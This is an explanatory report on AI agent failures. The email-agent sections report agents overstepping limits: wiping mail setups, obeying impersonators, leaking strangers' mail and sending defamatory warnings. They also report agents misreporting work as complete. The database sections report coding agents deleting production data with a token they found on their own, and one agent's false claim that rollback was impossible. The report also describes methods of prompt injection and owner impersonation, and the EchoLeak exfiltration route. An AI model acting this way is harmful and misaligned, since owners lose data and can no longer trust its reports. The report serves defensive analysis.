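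Routine mail caused problems even before anyone attacked. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered because the instruction didn't define when a message was finished. The owner needed several days of revisions to fix this and eventually restricted the agent to unread mail.

### The secret that stayed in the mailbox

Natalie Shapira, the study's first author, asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret, a made-up password. Ash agreed, but then revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. She asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, because its setup was incomplete, and it suggested some partial remedies. When she kept pressing, Ash looked for other methods and offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and confirmed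 when Ash asked her to. Ash then wiped its local email setup and said the account reset was complete.

The email containing the secret was still on the servers of Proton, the mail provider, and Ash's owner saw it when he opened the mailbox on Proton's website. Ash had destroyed only its own access to the mailbox. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Ash asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, as owners usually want, but it asked the person making the request, who had no authority over the account, instead of its owner. An approval prompt from the harness would have gone to the owner. The next day, Ash wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, publicly revealing that the secret it had tried to protect existed.

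### Why agents report work they have not done

Ash correctly announced that the reset had run, but it was wrong about the result. Whether the email still existed depended on a server that Ash had not checked and could no longer reach.

The study describes several milder versions of this error. When a researcher complained that Ash had published his name, Ash removed the names from its memory files and assured him that the record was gone. The conversation in its context window still contained the names, and a second researcher soon caught the contradiction. In another test, Ash was asked to monitor a file, and it started two background programs that would have run forever and declared the setup complete. Another agent, Mira, promised to refuse certain file requests, but the researchers could not find the new policy in its memory files. Without such an entry, the promise may not carry over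 to the next session.

An agent asked whether it has finished may only repeat its claim, but asking it to redo the work can help. An agent called Jarvis listed six emails for a 12-hour period, then found 18 when a researcher told it to cross-check. The safest check is one made without the agent. After a deletion, for example, ordinary software could look for the message on the mail server and show the owner the result. Ash's owner did this by hand when he opened Proton's website.

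An agent's false reports do more damage in a mailbox than in a folder of files, because the owner often passes them on to other people. For example, if an agent wrongly reports that it has deleted a misdirected contract, and the owner repeats this to a client, the owner has made a false statement in their own name.

### How strangers obtained private mail

Another researcher, Aditya, used a technical fault to get mail that Ash was storing. An email he had sent to Ash had arrived empty, so he complained on Discord, rejected the fixes Ash offered and accused it of breaching privacy. After Ash apologised, Aditya said that time was short and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, supposedly to make his own easier to find. Ash gave him 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines, most of which were unrelated to him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash handed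 over nine more emails that didn't concern him.

The researchers had given Jarvis a fictional owner, Danny, and planted his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in his email. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. But when Aditya asked for the recent emails and their contents, Jarvis supplied the message with the Social Security number and bank details unredacted.

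A filter on outgoing messages could have caught the Social Security number in either case, because such numbers have a recognisable format. It would have missed another email in the same mailbox, in which a friend of Danny's told him a personal secret. The more basic fault was that neither agent verified that Aditya was entitled to any of the mail. A mail provider checks this with a password. Both agents had access to the mailbox and used it for someone who had none, which made them confused deputies.

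### How a researcher impersonated the owner

Ash refused some requests and referred the person to its owner, Chris. One researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris". Ash detected the impersonation because Discord gives each user a permanent ID that does not change with the name. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange there, so it relied on the name and tone and accepted the impostor as its owner. It deleted its memory and configuration files on request and gave the impostor administrative access.

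Shapira later used the same method to send a message through Ash. Posing as Chris, she invented an emergency in which a named person was threatening him, and told Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other people as well. Within minutes, recipients were asking her about the warning. If the named person had been real, the owner would have had to explain a defamatory message that he had not written or seen, and he could not have taken it back.

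The researchers suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. It would be safer for the harness to check the sender's ID and refuse privileged requests from anyone but the owner, because then the check wouldn't depend on the model. This is harder with email, because the name on a message is as easy to change as a Discord display name, and even a genuine address may belong to a stolen account.

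### Attacks that failed, and the missing failure rate

The agents also resisted many attacks. Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender, even when Shapira called it a technical challenge and then a harmless experiment. Jarvis refused to change a bank account number in stored mail by editing the server's files, although Aditya argued that the storage it shared with the server made the edit legitimate. In other tests, an agent decoded a disguised message, recognised it as an attempt to spread harmful instructions to other agents, and refused to pass it on. It also rejected instructions hidden in an image.

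A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that someone had stolen his Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message, but the check they used was unreliable. They confirmed their owner's identity by asking him on Discord, one of the accounts the email described as stolen. A real thief could have passed that check, and the agents would have refused a real owner who had lost his accounts.

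Dividing the number of successful attacks by the total would not give a valid failure rate for this study. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures were possible, which requires only one example, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. The participants also changed their approach until something worked. Several tried to impersonate an owner before one found the private-channel method.

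The cases are also not enough to rank the two models, because different people attacked different agents in different ways and nobody ran the same set of attacks on both. The agents that gave away email ran on Kimi K2.5, but so did Ash and Jarvis when they refused to forge a sender and alter records.

### How planted text becomes an instruction

Most of these attackers talked to the agents directly. Prompt injection doesn't require a conversation, because an attacker can plant text in an email, an attachment, a web page or a shared document for the agent to read later. Attackers can also plant text in code repositories. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) cites a flaw in GitHub Copilot that could let an attacker run commands this way.

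Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never executes the text. Language models have no equivalent separation, so they have to judge which parts of their context window to follow. Email makes this especially hard because ordinary messages are full of legitimate requests, such as "Please send me the minutes", that the agent may need to act on.

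Planted text can also arrive after the agent has accepted a document. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to them in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added instructions for invented holidays. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording them until it complied in every case. Ash removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked, so the researcher might have been able to influence that agent too.

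### EchoLeak

An attacker can use planted text to steal data even from an assistant that cannot send email. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's mail and files to answer questions. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found a flaw, now known as EchoLeak, that let an attacker steal data through Copilot by sending the employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*.

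The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions missed it because it read like a request to its human recipient. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot then followed the planted instructions and wrote confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically loaded the image by sending that address to a server, which passed the details to the attacker.

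Microsoft had two defences against this last step. One removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The other blocked images from unapproved websites, so Aim Security routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot.

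Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes such links and images from outside mail, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

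Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, although the only known extraction was the researchers' demonstration. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which a phishing email led the assistant to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link. EchoLeak required no click, so a suspicious employee would have had no chance to stop the theft.

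*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes the same problem outside Microsoft. ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with invisible text instructing the tool to find sensitive mail and visit a web address that contained what it found. The request came from the research service rather than the user's computer, so the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it.

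Read-only access would have protected Yue's messages from deletion, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, which only required Copilot to read the mail and display an answer. To know whether an agent can send data out, its owner has to consider every way it can cause a request to another computer, including loading a picture.

### The argument that injection will always work

Microsoft closed the routes that EchoLeak used. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that fixing routes one at a time cannot protect an agent that acts on its own. In their example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command for a filter to find, but it is still dangerous because the approval may be false.

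Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by giving false information about one of these factors, such as a forged approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

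The formal argument involves two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the approval is real and one in which it is forged. The agent has the same evidence in both, so it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore carries out the forged request with probability *p* and blocks the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1. An agent that accepts only 5% of such requests will block 95% of the genuine ones. A more intelligent model faces the same trade-off unless it can find evidence that distinguishes the two situations.

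One test of how models handle forged claims used an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The assistant could send mail, but its user had authorised only reading tasks, such as summarising messages. A second model, which knew the assistant's standing instructions, wrote emails designed to make it send something. The second model revised its email after each failure, with three independent series of up to 15 tries for each of 150 scenarios. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common successful method was to include a forged earlier message from the user in the email. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates of 63.3% on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

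Filters did poorly on this kind of deception. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one email claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two of Meta's injection filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. The test was harsh, because these filters look for planted commands and saw only the email, not what the user had authorised. But a company that relies on such a filter is exposed to the same failure.

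Training against injection didn't help either. SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injection, sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the emails claiming authority, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary version. Neither sent anything in response to 4,300 conventional injections, so the training gave no advantage against those in this test. It also seems to have made the model worse at judging authority.

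The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, the proof doesn't establish that an indistinguishable pair of situations always exists. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. In their experiment, the harness could have compared the forged message with its record of what the user had written. It could also have withheld the sending tool, since the user hadn't asked for anything that required it, and every one of those attacks would have failed. The 96.7% was measured with the model's judgement as the only defence.

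The argument is much stronger for an assistant that must act, without asking anyone, on claims it cannot verify. Many owners want a mail agent to work this way, because checking each claim themselves would take up the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Keeping planted text away from decisions

One defense is to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a design that does this, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model receives only the owner's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads the emails but has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or a file name. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and enforces rules about its use.

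Suppose an owner asks such an agent to send Maria the report she requested. The program finds Maria's latest email, extracts the name of the report, fetches the file and sends it to her address in the owner's contacts. Planted text in the email can still supply the wrong file name, but it can't add a step that forwards the whole inbox, because the program is written before the second model reads the message. If someone has taken over Maria's account and asks for the payroll file, the software needs a rule about whether Maria may receive it.

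Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that complete isolation also blocks legitimate instructions. If a real approval arrives by email, an agent that isn't allowed to act on outside text has to ignore it. This is a serious drawback when the owner's request is as vague as "deal with my inbox", because the right steps depend on what the messages contain. The system could ask the owner in such cases, which solves the verification problem but adds approval prompts. The drawback is small for a clear request like the one about Maria's report.

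Companies already use parts of this approach. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it (a technique called spotlighting) and has developed FIDES, a system that controls where information can flow. Spotlighting helps only if the marks change how the model treats the text, while FIDES can stop a forbidden transfer even if the model has followed planted instructions.

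Another approach is to limit the harm an injection can do, since some will succeed. Stealing data through an agent requires access to private data, untrusted content that carries the attacker's instructions, and a way to send information out. Meta's Rule of Two, which Shapira and colleagues cite, is roughly that an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these in one session. The rule's version of the third condition also includes the ability to change things.

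A mail agent normally has all of them, so following the rule means giving up part of the job. The agent could write drafts for the owner to send, as long as displaying a draft doesn't load anything from outside. Or one agent could sort strangers' mail without access to the archive, while another searches the archive but never sees new outside mail. Splitting the work this way gives only partial protection, because the archive also contains old messages from strangers.

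The rule also does little to protect against false information. A planted email could make an agent report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the owner might then pay the wrong person without the agent sending anything. The owner still needs to confirm the change with the supplier by some means other than email.

Clear limits can also stop agents from sending unauthorised messages when nobody is attacking them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models an email thread that contained one authorised internal task and one unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, both rates fell to zero. GPT-5.2's rate fell only from 65% to 12%, which is a good reason to also enforce the rule in the software that sends the mail.

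### Injection success rates in late 2026

Developers publish some measurements of prompt injection in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The figures depend heavily on the task and on how many times the attacker may try. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the benchmark results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the card's results for agents that use a web browser.

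*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from October for its newer model, GPT-6 Sol. The model scored 99.99% for resisting direct attacks but 97.13% for resisting attacks in outside content, the kind a mail agent meets. In December Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's injection results.

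| Model | Test conditions | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 3.1% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's own test, attacks in outside content | about 2.9% | Cross |
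| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | Gray Swan tracker, up to 15 attempts | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (December) | Gray Swan tracker, up to 15 attempts | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show why the number of attempts matters. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20%, so the model is probably weak against some attacks and resists others however often they are repeated. An attacker can exploit this by trying many mailboxes. If the 2% rate for Opus 5 applied to real mailboxes, sending 15 emails to each of 1,000 owners would compromise about 20 mailboxes.

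Results from attack tests in one setting don't carry over to another. In tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat, attacks on a restricted coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. An agent that reads mail by clicking through a webmail page is closer to the second case.

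The models are improving. On the same Gray Swan benchmark, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In a public challenge that also went better than expected, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret by email from an OpenClaw assistant running on Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded (Willison, 2026).

That result seems to conflict with the 96.7% that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian achieved against a model of the same generation, but the assistants had different jobs. Irarrázaval's assistant had a flat rule never to reveal secrets or run commands because of an email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's had to decide whether an email showed that its user had authorised a reply, and the attacking model could refine its forgery after every failure. A flat rule is easier to follow, so owners should use one wherever the job allows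 it. Willison still advises against relying on the model where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out a more sophisticated attack.

Most published figures come from the companies that sell the models. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also runs private evaluations for AI developers. Its tracker matters most to people who choose their own model, as OpenClaw's users do. Two owners could give their agents the same mailbox, instructions and permissions, but one could be using a model that failed 2.3% of Gray Swan's tests and the other a model that failed 94.3%.

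## Production databases and services brought down by coding agents

In April 2026, an AI agent doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes car rental software, deleted the company's data and backups together. Unlike a prompt injection, the incident involved no attacker. PocketOS's customers run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking on its software. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a step-by-step account the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

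### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, a cloud provider, and had a staging environment (a test copy of its software) as well as its production system. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to Friday 24 April. The agent was working in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, which usually means that one part of the software is using a login that another part does not accept.

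The agent tried to solve the login problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a service's data, though Crane had not asked it to delete anything. A developer might have corrected the login or asked Crane about it.

To delete a volume, the agent needed a token, which Railway's servers accept as proof of permission. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the service. He writes that Railway did not warn him when he created it that it could also delete stored data.

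The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to control the service. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and an ID beginning "3d2c42fb". The ID didn't show that the volume belonged to production rather than staging. The API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Deleting a volume on Railway also deleted its backups. By Crane's account, all this took nine seconds, so he could hardly have stopped it even if he had been watching.

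### Thirty hours without an answer

On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so it lacked all reservations and new customers since then. He spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, email confirmations and Stripe payment records. Stripe was still billing the newest customers, but the restored database had no accounts for them, and Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

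Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. The figure seems to come from Crane's post, in which he wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again with the old backup, so the outage was probably shorter than 30 hours, though the gap in their records lasted longer.

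Railway did recover the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account from shortly afterwards, Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has everything back. Railway keeps copies at another site in case of a disaster such as losing a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel. The lasting damage was much smaller than Crane feared when he wrote his post, though the rental firms' Saturday had already been disrupted.

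### Which single change would have saved the data

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Railway accepts part of the blame but also cites the agent's behaviour and the kind of token Crane had created. All of these contributed, so it helps to change one at a time and ask whether the production data would have survived.

A different model might have asked Crane what to do, but the same model might also have asked on another day. Crane stresses that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship model. Newer models have since made similar mistakes, including Claude Opus 5 three months later. A better model makes such a deletion less likely, but nobody can say that it would have prevented this one.

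Cursor's safeguards are harder to judge. Crane quotes Cursor documentation describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He had also given the agent written rules, but these were instructions, not enforced limits. One rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. It did not literally cover the agent's request to Railway, which was not a Git command. If Cursor had held the command for Crane's approval, he would have seen an ID that meant nothing to him and the word `volumeDelete` in a task that called for no deletion. If he read that word, it would probably have been enough to make him reject the command. He doesn't say which approval settings he was using.

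PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it. This request would then have failed, although the agent might have found another credential. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a weaker token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's was the broadest kind, valid for the whole account. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear.

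Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but most of the types Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works and not what it can do there. The exception is OAuth, a login system for outside apps that offers finer permissions. Crane presumably wanted to manage the web addresses of his live service, so even a token restricted in this way would have needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the volume there. His complaint that he couldn't create a token just for domains therefore seems largely justified.

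Railway already had the safeguard most certain to have saved the data, a 48-hour window in which customers could undo a volume deletion, but it covered only deletions made in the control panel. Deletions through the API took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. If it had done so a week earlier, Crane could have restored the volume that same afternoon, regardless of the model, the rules or the token.

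The other failures still mattered. PocketOS had no recent backup outside Railway, and a backup the agent could not reach would have spared it most of the weekend's work. The delay also covers only deletions of whole volumes, so an agent with a login to the database can still delete the records inside it.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, an agent on Replit deleted records from a live database. Replit users describe the software they want, and an agent writes and runs it. The user in this case was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was nine days into building an app for its members. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

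Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. A company can enforce a freeze by setting its systems to reject changes, but Lemkin's freeze existed only in his messages to the agent. According to SaaStr, he had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent could still run every command it could run before. SaaStr also says that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

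The agent's commands reached live data because the app used one database for both development and production, although SaaStr had assumed they were separate. By the agent's account, it acted after its queries returned no results. Clearing a development database and starting again is a common response to such a fault and does little harm when the records are made up, but here it destroyed real ones. A separate development database would have helped, unlike a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes.

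Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but only read the production one, through a copy that Replit keeps up to date. Because Replit enforces this limit, an agent that ignored all eleven warnings still couldn't delete the live records directly.

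An agent can still delete live data indirectly. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the live one. If the agent has removed a column of customer details in development, publishing removes it from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could delete data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and waits for the user's approval, but these safeguards depend on the user understanding what Replit is asking. For example, if the agent has renamed a table and the user doesn't confirm the renaming, Replit deletes the table's data.

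Part of the old arrangement lasted until June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss, when Replit shut down the databases that copied apps could still share with their originals. Some users would like the old arrangement back. In a forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for the split but finds it "a little annoying" during active development. Others suggest connecting the live app to the development database, or asking the agent for a script that copies development data into production. With either workaround, the agent's mistakes could reach live data again.

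### What an agent's confession is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked his agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had neither read Railway's documentation nor checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this as an admission "on the record, in writing".

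A person's confession is useful because the person may remember what they were thinking. A model has only the text in its context window, which now includes a question from an owner who has lost his database, and it generates a plausible reply to that text. Nothing checks the reply against the computation that produced the `volumeDelete` request. Both the model and Crane can read any notes it wrote before the call, and those notes would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

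The question also invites an apology that matches the deletion to the rules, because the agent can write one from just the list of rules, the record of the deletion and the request for an explanation. As with the apology to Yue, the agent could have written the same reply whether it had mistaken the volume for a staging volume, copied the wrong ID, or never produced any text about environments.

Replit's agent shows how inaccurate such a reply can be. It told Lemkin that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but he had been building the app for nine days. Some of the records may have been older, but the sentence reads more like a stock apology than a description of his project. The agent also said that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when asked. Lemkin had no record against which he could check either the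 panic or the score.

The agent's most consequential statement to Lemkin was that rolling the database back to an earlier version was impossible. He tried it anyway and recovered the data, which an owner who believed the agent might have abandoned. SaaStr describes the false statement as deception but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Ignorance would explain the statement just as well as deception.

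Parts of an agent's confession can still be useful because they can be checked. Log files can confirm that the PocketOS agent called `volumeDelete` and show whether it opened Railway's documentation beforehand. Crane also found that the rules the agent quoted were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own. Since the agent could quote them, they were in its context window when it replied and very probably when it acted. The agent therefore seems to have broken PocketOS's rules while it could still read them, whereas compaction had apparently removed Yue's instruction.

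The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be sceptical of the details of the incident because some came from the chatbot itself. An investigator could test the agent's claim that it "guessed" by running the same model a hundred times in a copy of the environment, with the same task and the same faulty login. The investigator could then run another hundred trials with the word "production" in the volume's ID. If the deletions nearly stopped, confusion between the environments was probably a cause. If they continued at the same rate, the agent's explanation would look much weaker.

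### When production looks like a test copy

Deleting something and rebuilding it is normal in staging, where nothing is worth keeping, but it can be disastrous in production. An agent can do this without any sign that it is deleting live data.

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. The Russian site SecurityLab (2026), retelling the developer's Reddit post, reports that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a shadow database, a scratch copy that the Prisma software empties and rebuilds. The agent entered the live database's address where the scratch copy's belonged, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables. It then rebuilt the database from outdated instructions that didn't include two of the tables, so those two disappeared entirely.

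A filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let this command through, and a person might well have approved it because it looked like a comparison. SecurityLab recommends requiring confirmation for `prisma migrate` commands, which would have stopped it if the developer knew what a shadow database was. A read-only login to the live database would have prevented the loss even if no one knew that.

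The agent noticed the damage within minutes, stopped, and accurately told the developer that it had destroyed the database. This allowed the developer to start recovering the site, mostly from backups and other copies of the data. The agent's response counts against Abdelwahab's generalisation that agents, unlike people, tend to keep going after a mistake instead of stopping to ask for help.

An error in the owner's set-up can have the same effect. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. Because he had set up the laptop incorrectly, his automation could not tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to remove. It destroyed the live network, the services and a database holding years of course data. Support staff at Amazon Web Services, which hosted the site,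 helped him restore the data. Grigorev later wrote that by letting the agent carry out the changes from start to finish, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

Having separate staging and production environments is therefore not enough. PocketOS had both, but the token the agent had also worked in production. Access controls also need to block an agent working in staging from changing production. An owner can test this safely by creating an empty volume or table in production and trying to delete it with each credential the agent can find.

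### The AWS interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to see what they are spending, stopped working for 13 hours after an AI agent made changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and that Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*).

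Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to user error in the form of a misconfigured role (the set of permissions an account carries). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The interruption affected only one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the region was one of two in mainland China.

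The two accounts are closer than their headlines suggest. Both describe a small disruption to one service and permissions that were too broad. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not name Kiro or deny that the agent chose to delete the environment.

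They do differ on whether there was a second incident. Rosner-Uddin's sources describe an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon says in that article that "both instances" were user error and that the second didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. The rebuttal calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if the second event affected a system that Amazon doesn't count as part of AWS, but Amazon hasn't explained what went wrong.

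The faulty role and Kiro's choice of repair both contributed to the interruption, although Amazon called it "user error, not AI error" and described the agent's part as a coincidence. A correct role would have blocked Kiro's attempt to delete the environment, but the service would also have stayed up if Kiro had chosen a more cautious repair. Amazon argues that an engineer could have deleted the environment by hand, and says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. But it gave no figures, and deleting a live environment would be a strange first choice for an experienced engineer. Correcting the role is still the better fix, because it protects against mistakes by both people and agents.

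Amazon employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. They also said that the engineers in these incidents had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but approval from the engineer who started the agent is no substitute for a colleague's review. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training.

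A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's retail website. Fortune (2026) reports four serious incidents there in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for an internal meeting, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Nolan cites a CNBC report that Amazon deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. The note shows that people inside Amazon took the connection seriously, but it lists several factors for a whole series of outages, so it can't establish what caused any one of them.

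### Credentials that nobody gave the agent

Kiro's excessive permissions came from the account of the engineer using it. Replit's agent and Opus 5 had direct access to the databases they damaged. Of these agents, only the one at PocketOS used a credential that nobody had given it.

A script that copies a database every night uses the login its author wrote into it and stops working if that login fails. An agent whose login fails looks for another way to complete the task. Reading nearby files is often the right next step because they may explain the error, but they may also contain a working token. Malicious software has searched computers for credentials for decades, but this agent was working for the owner of the files.

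Railway's servers could not detect that the request came from an agent, because the credential was a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request like one from a developer or an automated release system.

An agent can use any credential in any file it can open, including those its owner has forgotten, so permission to read a folder can let it delete a database. Developers have long left tokens in configuration files, and a forgotten token did little harm as long as nobody opened the file, but agents open such files routinely. Before starting an agent, its owner can search the disk for tokens, revoke those no longer needed, and run the agent under an account that cannot open the files containing the rest.

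For agents, Railway recommends a connection that leaves no tokens on the disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage, and the resulting tokens expire quickly. The connection restricts an agent only while the agent is using it, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he claims that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". By his own account, the PocketOS agent skipped Railway's safer routes and called the API directly. Another agent could do the same if it found an old token, although Railway's 48-hour delay would now give the owner time to undo a deletion.

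### Customers who never chose the agent

The rental firms, some of them PocketOS customers for five years, had not installed Cursor and probably didn't know that an agent was working on the system behind their bookings. Baude and Yue had chosen to try an agent on their own files and mail, whereas the rental firms bore the risk of a decision PocketOS had made. The people waiting for their cars had no connection to PocketOS.

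A supplier's employee can also delete a database, and customers have never chosen those employees either, but an employer can usually say which systems an employee has logins for. Crane could not have said which systems his agent could reach, because he didn't know what the token could do or that the agent would look for one.

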